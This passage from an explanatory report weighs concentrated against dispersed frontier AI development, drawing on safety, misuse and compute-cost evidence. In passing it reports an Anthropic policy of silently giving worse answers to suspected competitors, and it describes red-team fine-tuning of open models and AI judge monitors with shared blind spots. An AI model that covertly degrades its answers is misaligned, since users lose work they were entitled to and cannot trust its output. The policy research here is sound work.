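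Infobae also reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. Both companies have their own commercial interests, but anyone who proposes fewer developers for safety reasons should expect the same suspicion, particularly if they run one of the developers that would remain.

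### Who would check a single project

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed the case for merging Western AI development. Their main worry is that a single project would remove some of the people best able to watch it. A rival developer's engineers can recognise a serious fault in a frontier model and have a motive to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems widely and cheaply. Without it, the public would probably have weaker AI, and the project would have less reason to assure anyone that its models were not biased in its favour. The project would also be more closely tied to the government.

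Defenders of a single project can reply that its founders could build in other checks on its power. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them. Its charter could ban it from funding political lobbying or investing in the media, and require it to publish its risk analyses. In Belfield's version, the project would also have to keep most of its allies more or less satisfied, because they could withdraw.

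Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be easier to reverse than competition. A company with rivals loses customers if it stops serving them, but a monopoly can break its charter without loss unless somebody enforces it. An ally's threat to withdraw and withhold chips would probably also weaken once the project had the chips it needed.

Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though they call this very uncertain. That guess depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent. Suppose that merging projects would halve that risk but add 8 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should oppose the merger, because it would lower the risk by only 5 points. Someone who puts it at 60 per cent and believes that merging could halve it should support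 the merger, because the risk would fall by 30 points.

### A prize for thieves and rival states

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could call on the government's best protection. This would be a clear improvement on 2024, when Belfield found that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by researchers at RAND. A company below that level is unlikely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal staff. But a single project would be worth more to a thief. Hadshar and Davidson expect more serious attacks on it, possibly before its defences were ready. They also see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several projects. Anyone planning a coup would also have only one organisation to capture.

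Pooling Western chips might widen the American lead over China, which would leave more time for caution later. China could respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. In the race model, such a response could cancel the benefit. If five projects with an enmity of 0.5 become two hostile blocs with an enmity of 1, and everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk in the table stays at 67 per cent.

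Belfield hopes that including allies would calm rival states. An American president would find it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret if allied governments and companies had to agree to it. The project could also share evidence about when it was training a model. But Belfield would exclude China from the project and keep restricting its access to advanced chips, so Chinese leaders might reasonably doubt that the project was peaceful.

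### Even a well-behaved AI could be an act of aggression

Even if one project succeeds completely and its AI does exactly what its makers intend, everyone else has to live with those intentions. An AI that could advance technology by a century in a few years would give its owner's laws, beliefs and economic system an advantage that no other society could match, even if nobody used it as a weapon. The makers might also, with good motives, abolish things that many people value, such as work. Some critics therefore regard one actor's deployment of general AI as an act of aggression, whether or not the AI is aligned.

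Other governments might attack a foreign AI project's data centres pre-emptively. They can't easily check whether the AI is safe or whose values it has, so they may expect either extinction or permanent subjection. Suppose a government values its present situation at 100, a lost war at 0, and life under the other side's AI at 20. If an attack would either restore the present situation or lead to a lost war, it is worth trying at any chance of success above 20 per cent. If the project could credibly promise that the country would keep its independence and share the benefits, life under the AI might be worth 70, and the attack would need a chance of success above 70 per cent. This supports Forethought's proposal to give countries outside the project major benefits and reassurances about their sovereignty.

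Armstrong and colleagues mention, but don't analyse, the worst case for the race model, in which enmity exceeds 1 and a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. During the Cold War, some people did say they would rather die than live under the other side.

One reply to these objections is that nobody asked the whole world for permission to industrialise either. Inventors constantly change other people's lives, and liberal societies allow it as long as the inventors obey the law. A developer might simply sell an AI that serves its customers' purposes, and states rarely attack a rival just for becoming richer. This reply is strong if progress is slow enough for other countries to buy the technology or build their own, but much weaker if the first developer gets too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Its strength also depends on how the developer uses its AI, since destroying rivals'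 chips would be an attack by any standard and selling a service would not.

### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

The case for concentration depends on a developer without close rivals using the extra time to be careful. In the race model it always does, because each team wants only a successful AI project. A real leading developer could instead use the time to earn more money or extend its lead.

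If the leader uses less of its lead for safety when it has fewer rivals, the whole benefit of having fewer teams could disappear. When all teams know each other's capabilities, and both *µ* and enmity are 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. A leader that uses its entire lead for safety avoids disaster 33 per cent of the time with two teams and 17 per cent with five. If the leader of two teams uses only half its lead for safety, its chance of avoiding disaster also falls to 17 per cent.

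There are political reasons to expect a national project to pause for less time than its lead would allow. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if a government creates a project to beat China, pausing it becomes harder to justify, however large the lead. A secretive project may also misjudge its lead. Belfield blames secrecy for several Cold War panics that encouraged the arms race, including the American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap", because it left too few people able to question the evidence.

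A developer could answer these doubts by committing itself before it has the lead. Jagran Josh's *Why Sam Altman Rejects GPU Monopoly for Safe AI Development* quotes a post by The Information about an internal OpenAI effort of this kind, called "pacing 2.0", which would set limits on AI systems that can continuously improve themselves. But OpenAI would be setting its own limits and could presumably change them.

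Forethought suggests a commitment by the state instead. The United States would pause frontier development for one month when AI crossed certain capability thresholds, and would invite other countries to draft treaties on what should happen next. Forethought is unsure that anyone could enforce this, and a month is very little time to negotiate a treaty. But the pause would at least give outsiders a date to check whether the United States had kept its word.

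## The view that many developers and open models would be safer

If a monopoly over general AI went wrong, there might be nobody outside it strong enough to correct it. Some writers therefore want the technology to have many owners, and want developers to publish their work so that others can inspect and use it.

### Hibbard's *Open Source AI*

A few years after his argument with Yudkowsky, Hibbard wrote a short paper in favour of publishing AI designs. He compared the people who design and pay for powerful AI to elected representatives, because their decisions affect everyone. Representatives can serve themselves at the voters' expense, and the usual protection is to let voters see what they do. Hibbard thought the same protection for AI required an open-source design, which anyone can read, copy and change. He also thought law and public opinion would have to recognise AI developers as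 humanity's agents, or the developers might feel no duty to represent any interests but their own.

Hibbard's second reason was that designs contain mistakes. Yudkowsky hoped for a mathematical proof that an AI would stay friendly as it changed itself. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later helped found DeepMind, had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard sided with Legg, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world. He thought that without a proof, the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to search the design for flaws. The same people could check a proof if somebody found one.

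Hibbard also expected openness to make the politics of AI more cooperative, since people would know that experts they trusted were involved in the decisions. His evidence was Vis5D, visualisation software that he had made open source in 1989. Its users were generous and helpful, whereas a proprietary system in his department caused mistrust. He called this evidence anecdotal. Vis5D's users also probably had little to gain by cheating one another.

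Hibbard's argument about corruption fits today's models less well than the ones he imagined. He expected developers to choose an explicit reward, so anyone with the design could see whether that reward was profit. Developers who call a model open now usually publish only its weights, or parameters. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such a release leaves out the training data and the training process, where an outsider might learn what the developer rewarded. Hibbard's argument therefore supports much fuller disclosure than most open models come with.

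### Resilience and a research commons

Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares two policies. Nonproliferation limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models. Resilience prepares society to withstand harm wherever it comes from.

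Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, partly because nonproliferation relies on a single barrier. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and costs keep falling, so a government would need increasingly harsh measures to maintain that barrier. If someone stole a model's weights, there might be little else to protect the public. When there are few models, many people also share the same weaknesses. They compare this with the 2000s, when worms could attack huge numbers of machines because the computers all ran Microsoft Windows.

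They accept that if AI did become superintelligent, competition and open models might make it harder to control, so they recommend promoting both cautiously and being ready to change course. Their case depends a good deal on their forecast, but some people accept the policy without it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the forecast but grants that the policies may still be right, because defenders must not fall behind attackers.

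Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, is more concerned with who can do research. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), he proposed a research commons, supported by governments, philanthropists and companies, that would give scientists from many institutions enough chips, models and support to work at the frontier. He doesn't expect it to match the budgets of the largest companies, but thinks that having less money might lead its researchers to methods those companies overlook. He thinks safety depends on correcting errors, and that medicine and aviation became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions.

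As an example of what worries him, Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. But the reversal also suggests that outsiders can influence a company with closed models, at least when they find out what it is doing.

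### Altman's warning

Sam Altman said in August 2026 that control of AI by a single company or government would be "very, very bad", according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). On 23 August he told the podcaster David Senra that fear of losing control of AI could lead to concentrated power, because frightened people might give up a lot of liberty for safety.

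Altman has an obvious interest in this debate. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*, took his remark as a veiled reference to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours more regulation. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its strongest models closed, so it would benefit from light regulation without giving those models away. According to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy" In The US*, Altman owns no equity in OpenAI, but he still has the power and standing that come with leading it. His argument may still be right, but his support for it is weak evidence.

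### Developers, users and people with a say

Altman also said, "We are going to put this in the hands of people." That is a promise of many users. He told Senra that people should "deeply control the future", which is about who makes decisions. A company could keep the first promise and still leave every important decision to a few executives. The number of developers is a separate matter again, as some possible arrangements show:

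| Arrangement | Who develops the strongest models | Who can use them | Who decides what to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monopoly that sells to everyone | One company | Almost anyone, on its terms | Its managers |
| Several rival companies with closed models | A few companies | Almost anyone, on their terms | Each company's managers |
| A leading company that publishes its weights | One company, though others can modify its models | Anyone with suitable computers | Its managers, until release |
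| A project run jointly by many governments | One project | Whoever the governments allow | The governments |

Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, say open weights increase competition, widen access for poorer regions, and give more people influence over how AI develops. Z.AI publishes open models, so it has an interest in this argument. Wider access is the most certain of these benefits. A university in Kenya that adapts a Chinese open model gains a useful tool, but it has no say in what the Chinese company trains next.

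### Exit

Dispersal could restrain developers by letting people leave them. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, thinks that switching between language models can stay almost free, because models lack the features that tie customers to an operating system. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) concludes that competition between several closed developers is much less risky than a single laboratory, and that open models further reduce the risk of monopoly.

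The argument that customers can leave a developer that behaves badly assumes that they notice the bad conduct and dislike it. A government that buys surveillance software may be pleased with a product that harms its citizens. Leaving could also become harder if a customer's AI system held years of its records and ran most of its daily work.

Having several developers also gives staff somewhere else to work. An engineer who objects to a company's plans can threaten to join a rival, but if there is only one project, resigning means giving up frontier research. Konwinski complains that the best scientists can already reach the frontier only by joining a handful of secretive laboratories. His commons would give them another choice if it was good enough to attract them.

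### Rivals and outside researchers as checks

Naam also wants developers to use one another's AI systems to check one another's models. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) describe a more formal system, in which independent "judge" models rate other models on qualities such as accuracy and legality, and a "router" sends each request to a suitable one. Most of them work at Martian, a company that develops such routers. They cite Condorcet's jury theorem, by which the majority verdict of independent judges becomes more reliable as the number of judges grows, if each is right more often than not.

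The theorem needs the judges to be independent, and AI models may not be. Suppose that each of five reviewers finds 30 per cent of serious flaws. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds a given flaw is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent

Now suppose that half of all flaws are invisible to every reviewer because their makers trained them in similar ways, and that each reviewer finds 60 per cent of the rest. Each one still finds 30 per cent overall, but together they find only

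0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) ≈ 49 per cent

Adding more reviewers of the same kind could never raise this above 50 per cent.

Models from different developers may share blind spots, because developers often train a model on the outputs of another, a technique called distillation. Openness can add to the problem, because thousands of companies may build products on the same few open models. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in one of these models would spread to all the products built on it, and that the model's developer could not make anyone install a correction. Relying on so few models would recreate the monoculture that Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid.

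Rivals may also stop checking each other if they start to cooperate. The standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning would be modeled on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers, according to Infobae. Common standards could let each company be careful without falling behind the other two, but companies that write their rules together have less reason to expose one another's faults.

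Some independent research, such as studying how a model reaches its answers, requires both the model's weights and powerful computers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, these would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary desktop computer has. Publishing weights therefore does little to help researchers scrutinize a model unless somebody also pays for the computing, which is a good argument for Konwinski's commons.

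### The misuse objection

Hibbard saw that open designs might help malicious or incompetent people build harmful AI. Asya Bergal explored this danger in *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), written for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. She described a situation where very many people could build unsafe general AI before anyone could build a safe one. She thought this most likely if safety is much harder to achieve than capability, progress depends more on software than on computing power, individuals' computers improve quickly, and organisations cannot keep their software secret. Even if the first general AI were safe, it might be unable to protect people from unsafe ones built soon afterwards.

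In Bergal's situation, step 1 of the argument about concentrated capacity fails, and the main worry becomes the number of people who could cause a disaster. If each of N people with a dangerous system has a chance p of using it to cause a catastrophe, and they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person with access independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 0.001 per cent with ten people and 63 per cent with a million. These figures are invented, but they show why giving nearly everyone access can be dangerous even if almost all of them are harmless. This is an objection to giving many users unsupervised access, but it doesn't count against giving more people a say in what developers do.

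Narayanan and Kapoor reply that developers cannot prevent misuse by training models to refuse, because the information needed to recognise misuse is often unavailable to the model. When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, for example, it has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They would put the main defences at points an attack has to pass through, such as email filters and checks on orders for dangerous biological material. In the example above, defences that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would reduce the risk from 63 to about 1 per cent.

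In their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan add that programs better than any human at finding certain software flaws have been freely available for years. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites. They also admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, which requires laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. This weakens their reply, since a company can publish a model in a day, while a hospital may take years to improve its security.

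Hibbard argued instead that keeping AI secret would protect the small group controlling it, not the public. Secrecy may have worked for nuclear weapons because the people who control them would lose by using them, whereas a group that used AI selfishly would become more powerful. This is a strong argument against trusting an elite, but it doesn't explain how to stop a lone attacker. For that, Hibbard relied on well-meaning people and democratic governments building better AI first.

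### Testing an open model for misuse

OpenAI tried to measure the danger before it released its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, as a capable attacker might. They let it browse the web and rewarded it for success at tasks related to creating biological threats. They also trained it on hacking exercises. The resulting models were still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of risk in both biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology.

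These results helped OpenAI decide to release the model. The company was judging its own product, but it tested the right thing, because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. The comparison with other open models is less reassuring than it looks, because small increases in danger compound. If each new release may be 5 per cent more dangerous than the last, ten releases could raise the danger by 63 per cent, and nobody can withdraw the earlier models.

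Open models have become much stronger since then. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in tests by British and American government institutes, Kimi K3 was the best open model yet at offensive cyber tasks, though well behind the leading American ones. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. An attacker who cannot get around those safeguards may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful than the comparison suggests.

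The absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is some evidence that the models people have had are safe, but it is little evidence about much stronger ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes a little too far when it cautions that this absence is not evidence of safety. Naam says he would change his mind about spreading AI widely if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. A sensible policy could allow open release below a certain level of danger and forbid it above, but somebody would have to set that level before a developer crosses it.

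### Rivals under the same pressures

Several competing companies could stop one another from dominating even if they all wanted the same thing. Each would gain by exposing a rival's dangerous product or hiring its unhappy engineers. But if the worry is that developers serve investors instead of the public, competition helps only when some developers have different goals, or when customers and the law make selfish ones behave better.

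OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about open models, but News Anyway reports that both are worth nearly $1 trillion and have confidentially filed to go public. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. It also says that pausing work on its most capable models in September put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that shared standards are needed so that careful developers do not lose out. If so, competition limits the power of any one company but also pushes all of them to take risks.

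Companies in the same industry sometimes behave differently. Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo, which introduced self-driving cars cautiously, with Cruise and Uber, which were less careful. Waymo became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. In social media, by contrast, TikTok's success pressured competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms. They think the industries differ partly because people can usually trace a car crash to the company that made the car, whereas researchers still disagree about what harm social media does. Regulators also helped Waymo by punishing a less careful rival.

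AI companies' public disagreements are weaker evidence of different goals, because their positions often suit their businesses. Nvidia signed an industry letter against restricting open models, and it sells chips to the people who run them. Anthropic did not sign the letter and has never released an open model.

Suppose each of five companies has a 20 per cent chance of keeping a public purpose. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one keeps it is about 67 per cent. If the same financial pressure decides the outcome for all five, the probability is still 20 per cent, and adding a sixth company with similar investors would not raise it. Adding Konwinski's commons might, because it would have different funders, although governments and philanthropists also want things in return for their money.

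## What it costs to build the strongest models, and to catch up with them

Konwinski's research commons could join the frontier only if it could pay for a frontier model, and step 1 of the argument about concentrated capacity assumes that hardly anyone can. The evidence for that assumption is mixed, because the strongest new model costs more to build each year, but a year later an equally good model can be built for less.

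### The largest training runs

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates AI trends from company disclosures, chip sales and satellite images. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of four to six times. Training costs have grown more slowly, by about 3.5 times a year, because chips have improved. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year. Dividing the fivefold growth in compute by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year, close to the 3.5 figure.

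The largest known training run took about 5 × 10^26 operations and produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. If the fivefold yearly growth had continued, the largest run of mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10^27. Outsiders cannot check this figure because no public estimate of training compute seems to exist for the closed models that led in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The growth rate is therefore well supported only up to 2025.

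### Data centres

Epoch measures data centres in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was the standard for AI work in 2023, and it performs about 10^15 operations a second. In 2003, Hibbard wanted governments to regulate learning machines above that speed.

The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has an estimated computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The biggest sites now draw nearly a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes. A typical one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

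China's sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of power for its computers and an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. If chips achieve 40 per cent of their top speed during training, a run the size of Grok 4's would take

Colossus 2: 5 × 10^26 / (1,500,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 830,000 seconds, or about 10 days

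Horinger: 5 × 10^26 / (81,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 15 million seconds, or about 6 months

The Chinese site at Horinger could repeat the largest known training run of 2025, but a developer that had only that site would learn from one such run while its American rival tried many.

### Capital spending

Most of the money for these buildings comes from four companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected their forecasts of capital spending for 2026:

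| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The four spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more in that quarter than their businesses brought in. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely in 2027 unless the industry slows down. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

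These totals cover more than frontier AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and cloud companies rent much of their computing to ordinary businesses. Epoch AI points out that a lot of the world's AI compute is not used by the leading AI developers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) adds that part of the money secures leases and power contracts for later years. The companies' own accounts reliably show what they spent, but not what any model cost.

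### What the developers themselves use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. The uncertainty is large, especially for DeepMind, whose figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million because Google does not publish how it divides its chips.

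OpenAI says it had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch says the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Its longer-term plans are less certain. Sam Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported, citing an unnamed source, that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods and may count different things, so they don't show whether OpenAI had cut its plans.

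In October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its sale of shares. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Estimates of its future spending commitments vary widely. Bloomberg counted $417 billion of commitments since the end of 2025, while the headline of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives a higher figure. The *New York Times* reached $807 billion by including agreements that remain conditional, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

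A developer has to make these promises years before it knows how many customers it will have. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic could go bankrupt if its growth came a year later than it had assumed. A newcomer therefore needs both enough money for a training run and backers who can survive a wrong forecast of demand.

### Borrowing the money

Step 1 concerns organisations that have the resources or can raise them. Anthropic, for example, announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that paid for the programme, none of which Anthropic had to provide in cash.

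In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies them, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders asked 5.75 per cent interest on the main part that Broadcom supports and 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion without that support.

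If the main part, $24 billion, had also cost 8.5 per cent, the interest would have been $660 million a year higher. That figure overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the lenders without it are also the last to be repaid, but it gives an idea of how much a developer gains from a large supplier that wants it to grow. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to limit the leading developers soon. This holds for companies with fast-growing revenue and a guarantor, but a university or a charity has neither. A company that provides such backing may also gain influence over the developer, as the FTC's study of cloud partnerships suggested.

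### Where a developer's money goes

The cost of a model includes experiments, staff and serving users as well as the final training run, though people often quote only the cost of that run.

Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of three developers. Its figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they had to publish when they sold shares. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports and do not separate staff from other costs.

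| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

The press reports imply that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, which seems slightly low. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article on the draft prospectus that puts the figure at $7.3 billion.

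None of the three companies separates the cost of final training runs from the cost of experiments. Epoch estimates that experiments and other research used most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024, and that other developers show the same pattern. If that was true of Anthropic in 2025, final runs accounted for less than about a fifth of its total costs. A follower can save a good part of the cost of experiments, because it doesn't have to repeat those whose results the leader has published or whose success is visible in the leader's products.

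### The falling cost of a fixed ability

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but researchers' estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about 3 to 60 times a year.

The low figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected over 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted an equation that related each model's accuracy at predicting text to its size, its training data and its date. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor of 5.3 at the fast end and 1.8 at the slow end.

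Aaron Scher reached the high figure in a short analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher used scores on a collection of tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming to estimate how little compute a later model had used to match an earlier one.

How well a model predicts text reflects only the first stage of training, whereas its test scores also reflect better data and the later stages. Developers may also choose training material that resembles the tests, which raises scores more than ability. A later model can also learn from a stronger one through distillation. The compute used to train the later model then looks very small, because it excludes the compute someone else used to train the stronger one.

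In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important improvements save a large share of the compute in big training runs but very little in small ones. A single yearly rate of progress may therefore be misleading for a follower with small training runs. The low estimate is the safer guide to what a developer could save on its own, while the high one may be closer to what a follower saves by learning from a leader's model.

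Prices for users have also fallen. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. Because these prices reflect competition and the cost of running a model as well as the cost of training it, they are weak evidence of how much a rival must spend to build one. Total spending has kept rising because people use so much more AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of words that developers charge for, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which could slow the fall in prices.

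### How far behind the open models are

Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model without paying for its training, so the gap between open and closed models shows how long the leaders' abilities stay exclusive. Epoch researchers Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on a general index of ability, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025.

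How far open-weight models trail the strongest models varies with the task. On cyber abilities, the leading open-weight model in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it six to seven months behind. An index built from public tests may also miss weaknesses that users notice.

Customers mostly use closed models, even though open ones are often cheaper. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech in which closed models had about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue. It attributes this to switching costs and customers' dependence on one company's software, though some customers may think the best model is worth paying for. In either case, a company that matches an earlier leading model may still not earn enough to pay for developing the next one.

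### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known evidence against the cost barrier comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December 2024, its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million. A month later the company released R1, a reasoning model based on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Many people concluded that American developers had been wasting their money, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

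The calculation itself was simple. Training had taken 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

These hours are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on each word-piece and trained on 14.8 trillion word-pieces. The usual rule is six operations per parameter used per word-piece, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Completing them in the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training stage requires a normal speed for such chips. Grok 4 took about 150 times as much compute.

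DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, chip purchases, the cost of serving users and the additional training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek later reported in a *Nature* paper that this additional training cost only $294,000. The chips cost far more, and nobody could have entered the field with $6 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and the investment fund behind it had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, though this is an outside estimate and the fund also used computers for trading.

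A fair comparison is between the costs of final training runs. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the previous June, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older. If Sonnet cost $30 million and efficiency triples every year, matching it nine months later should cost about $13 million. DeepSeek beat that figure by a factor of two or three, not a hundred. Amodei runs a competitor and argued in the same essay for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but his account fits the general trend.

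DeepSeek's clever methods do not seem to have freed it from the need for hardware. In September 2026 The Information reported that it planned a major order of Huawei chips for a new data centre, and that component shortages could delay delivery. Leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discuss Huawei's systems and DeepSeek's own computing in detail, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Money will not solve this problem quickly, because American rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and Huawei lacks the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China will make for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

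### Both trends at once

Building the best model can become more expensive while matching an existing one becomes cheaper. Suppose the best model costs $1 billion to train, frontier compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency improves threefold a year, and the price of compute stays flat. A year later, a follower can match the original model for about $333 million, while the new frontier run costs $5 billion.

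However, a follower rarely wants to match the same model for ever. If it wants to stay one year behind the leader, its target moves:

| Year | New frontier run | Matching the original model | Matching last year's frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | – |
| 1 | $5 billion | $333 million | $333 million |
| 2 | $25 billion | $111 million | $1.7 billion |
| 3 | $125 billion | $37 million | $8.3 billion |

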